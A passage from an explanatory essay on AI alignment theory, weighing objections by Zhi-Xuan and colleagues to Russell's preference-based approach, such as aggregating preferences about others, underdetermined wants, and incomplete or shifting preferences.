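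The reply defends the goal but makes it much harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, and most of them saying yes. The same people might oppose such a chatbot once they considered the stories' writers as well as their own enjoyment. The broad reading needs this all-things-considered judgement, but raters usually give a narrower one. A choice between two clips of a robot shows even less about what a person cares about in the distant future.

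Adding up people's preferences is also harder when those preferences concern other people. Suppose Alice wants her son to be happy. A machine that sums everybody's preferences counts his happiness once through him and again through her, so a child with many loving relatives counts for more than an orphan. The sum would also include preferences to see others suffer. Russell lists the preferences of evil people among the open problems, and any rule for excluding them has to be based on something other than preferences.

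The broad reading also weakens the link between wants and behaviour. If a utility function may depend on whole histories, then someone who buys ten apples and two oranges might like apples better, or might care only about buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges. Both explanations fit the purchase, but the second doesn't help predict what the person will buy next time. This adds to the difficulty of telling wants from errors, and the designer has to restrict the possible wants before the machine can learn any of them.

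A wider definition doesn't make preferences complete or stable. The person choosing between freedom and security may still have no ranking, and Bob's wants are all-encompassing both before and after the videos change them. Russell could allow for gaps in people's preferences and add a rule for which changes count, but that rule would be the kind of norm Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. They accept that a single reward function is good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people already know how to weigh quality against cost.
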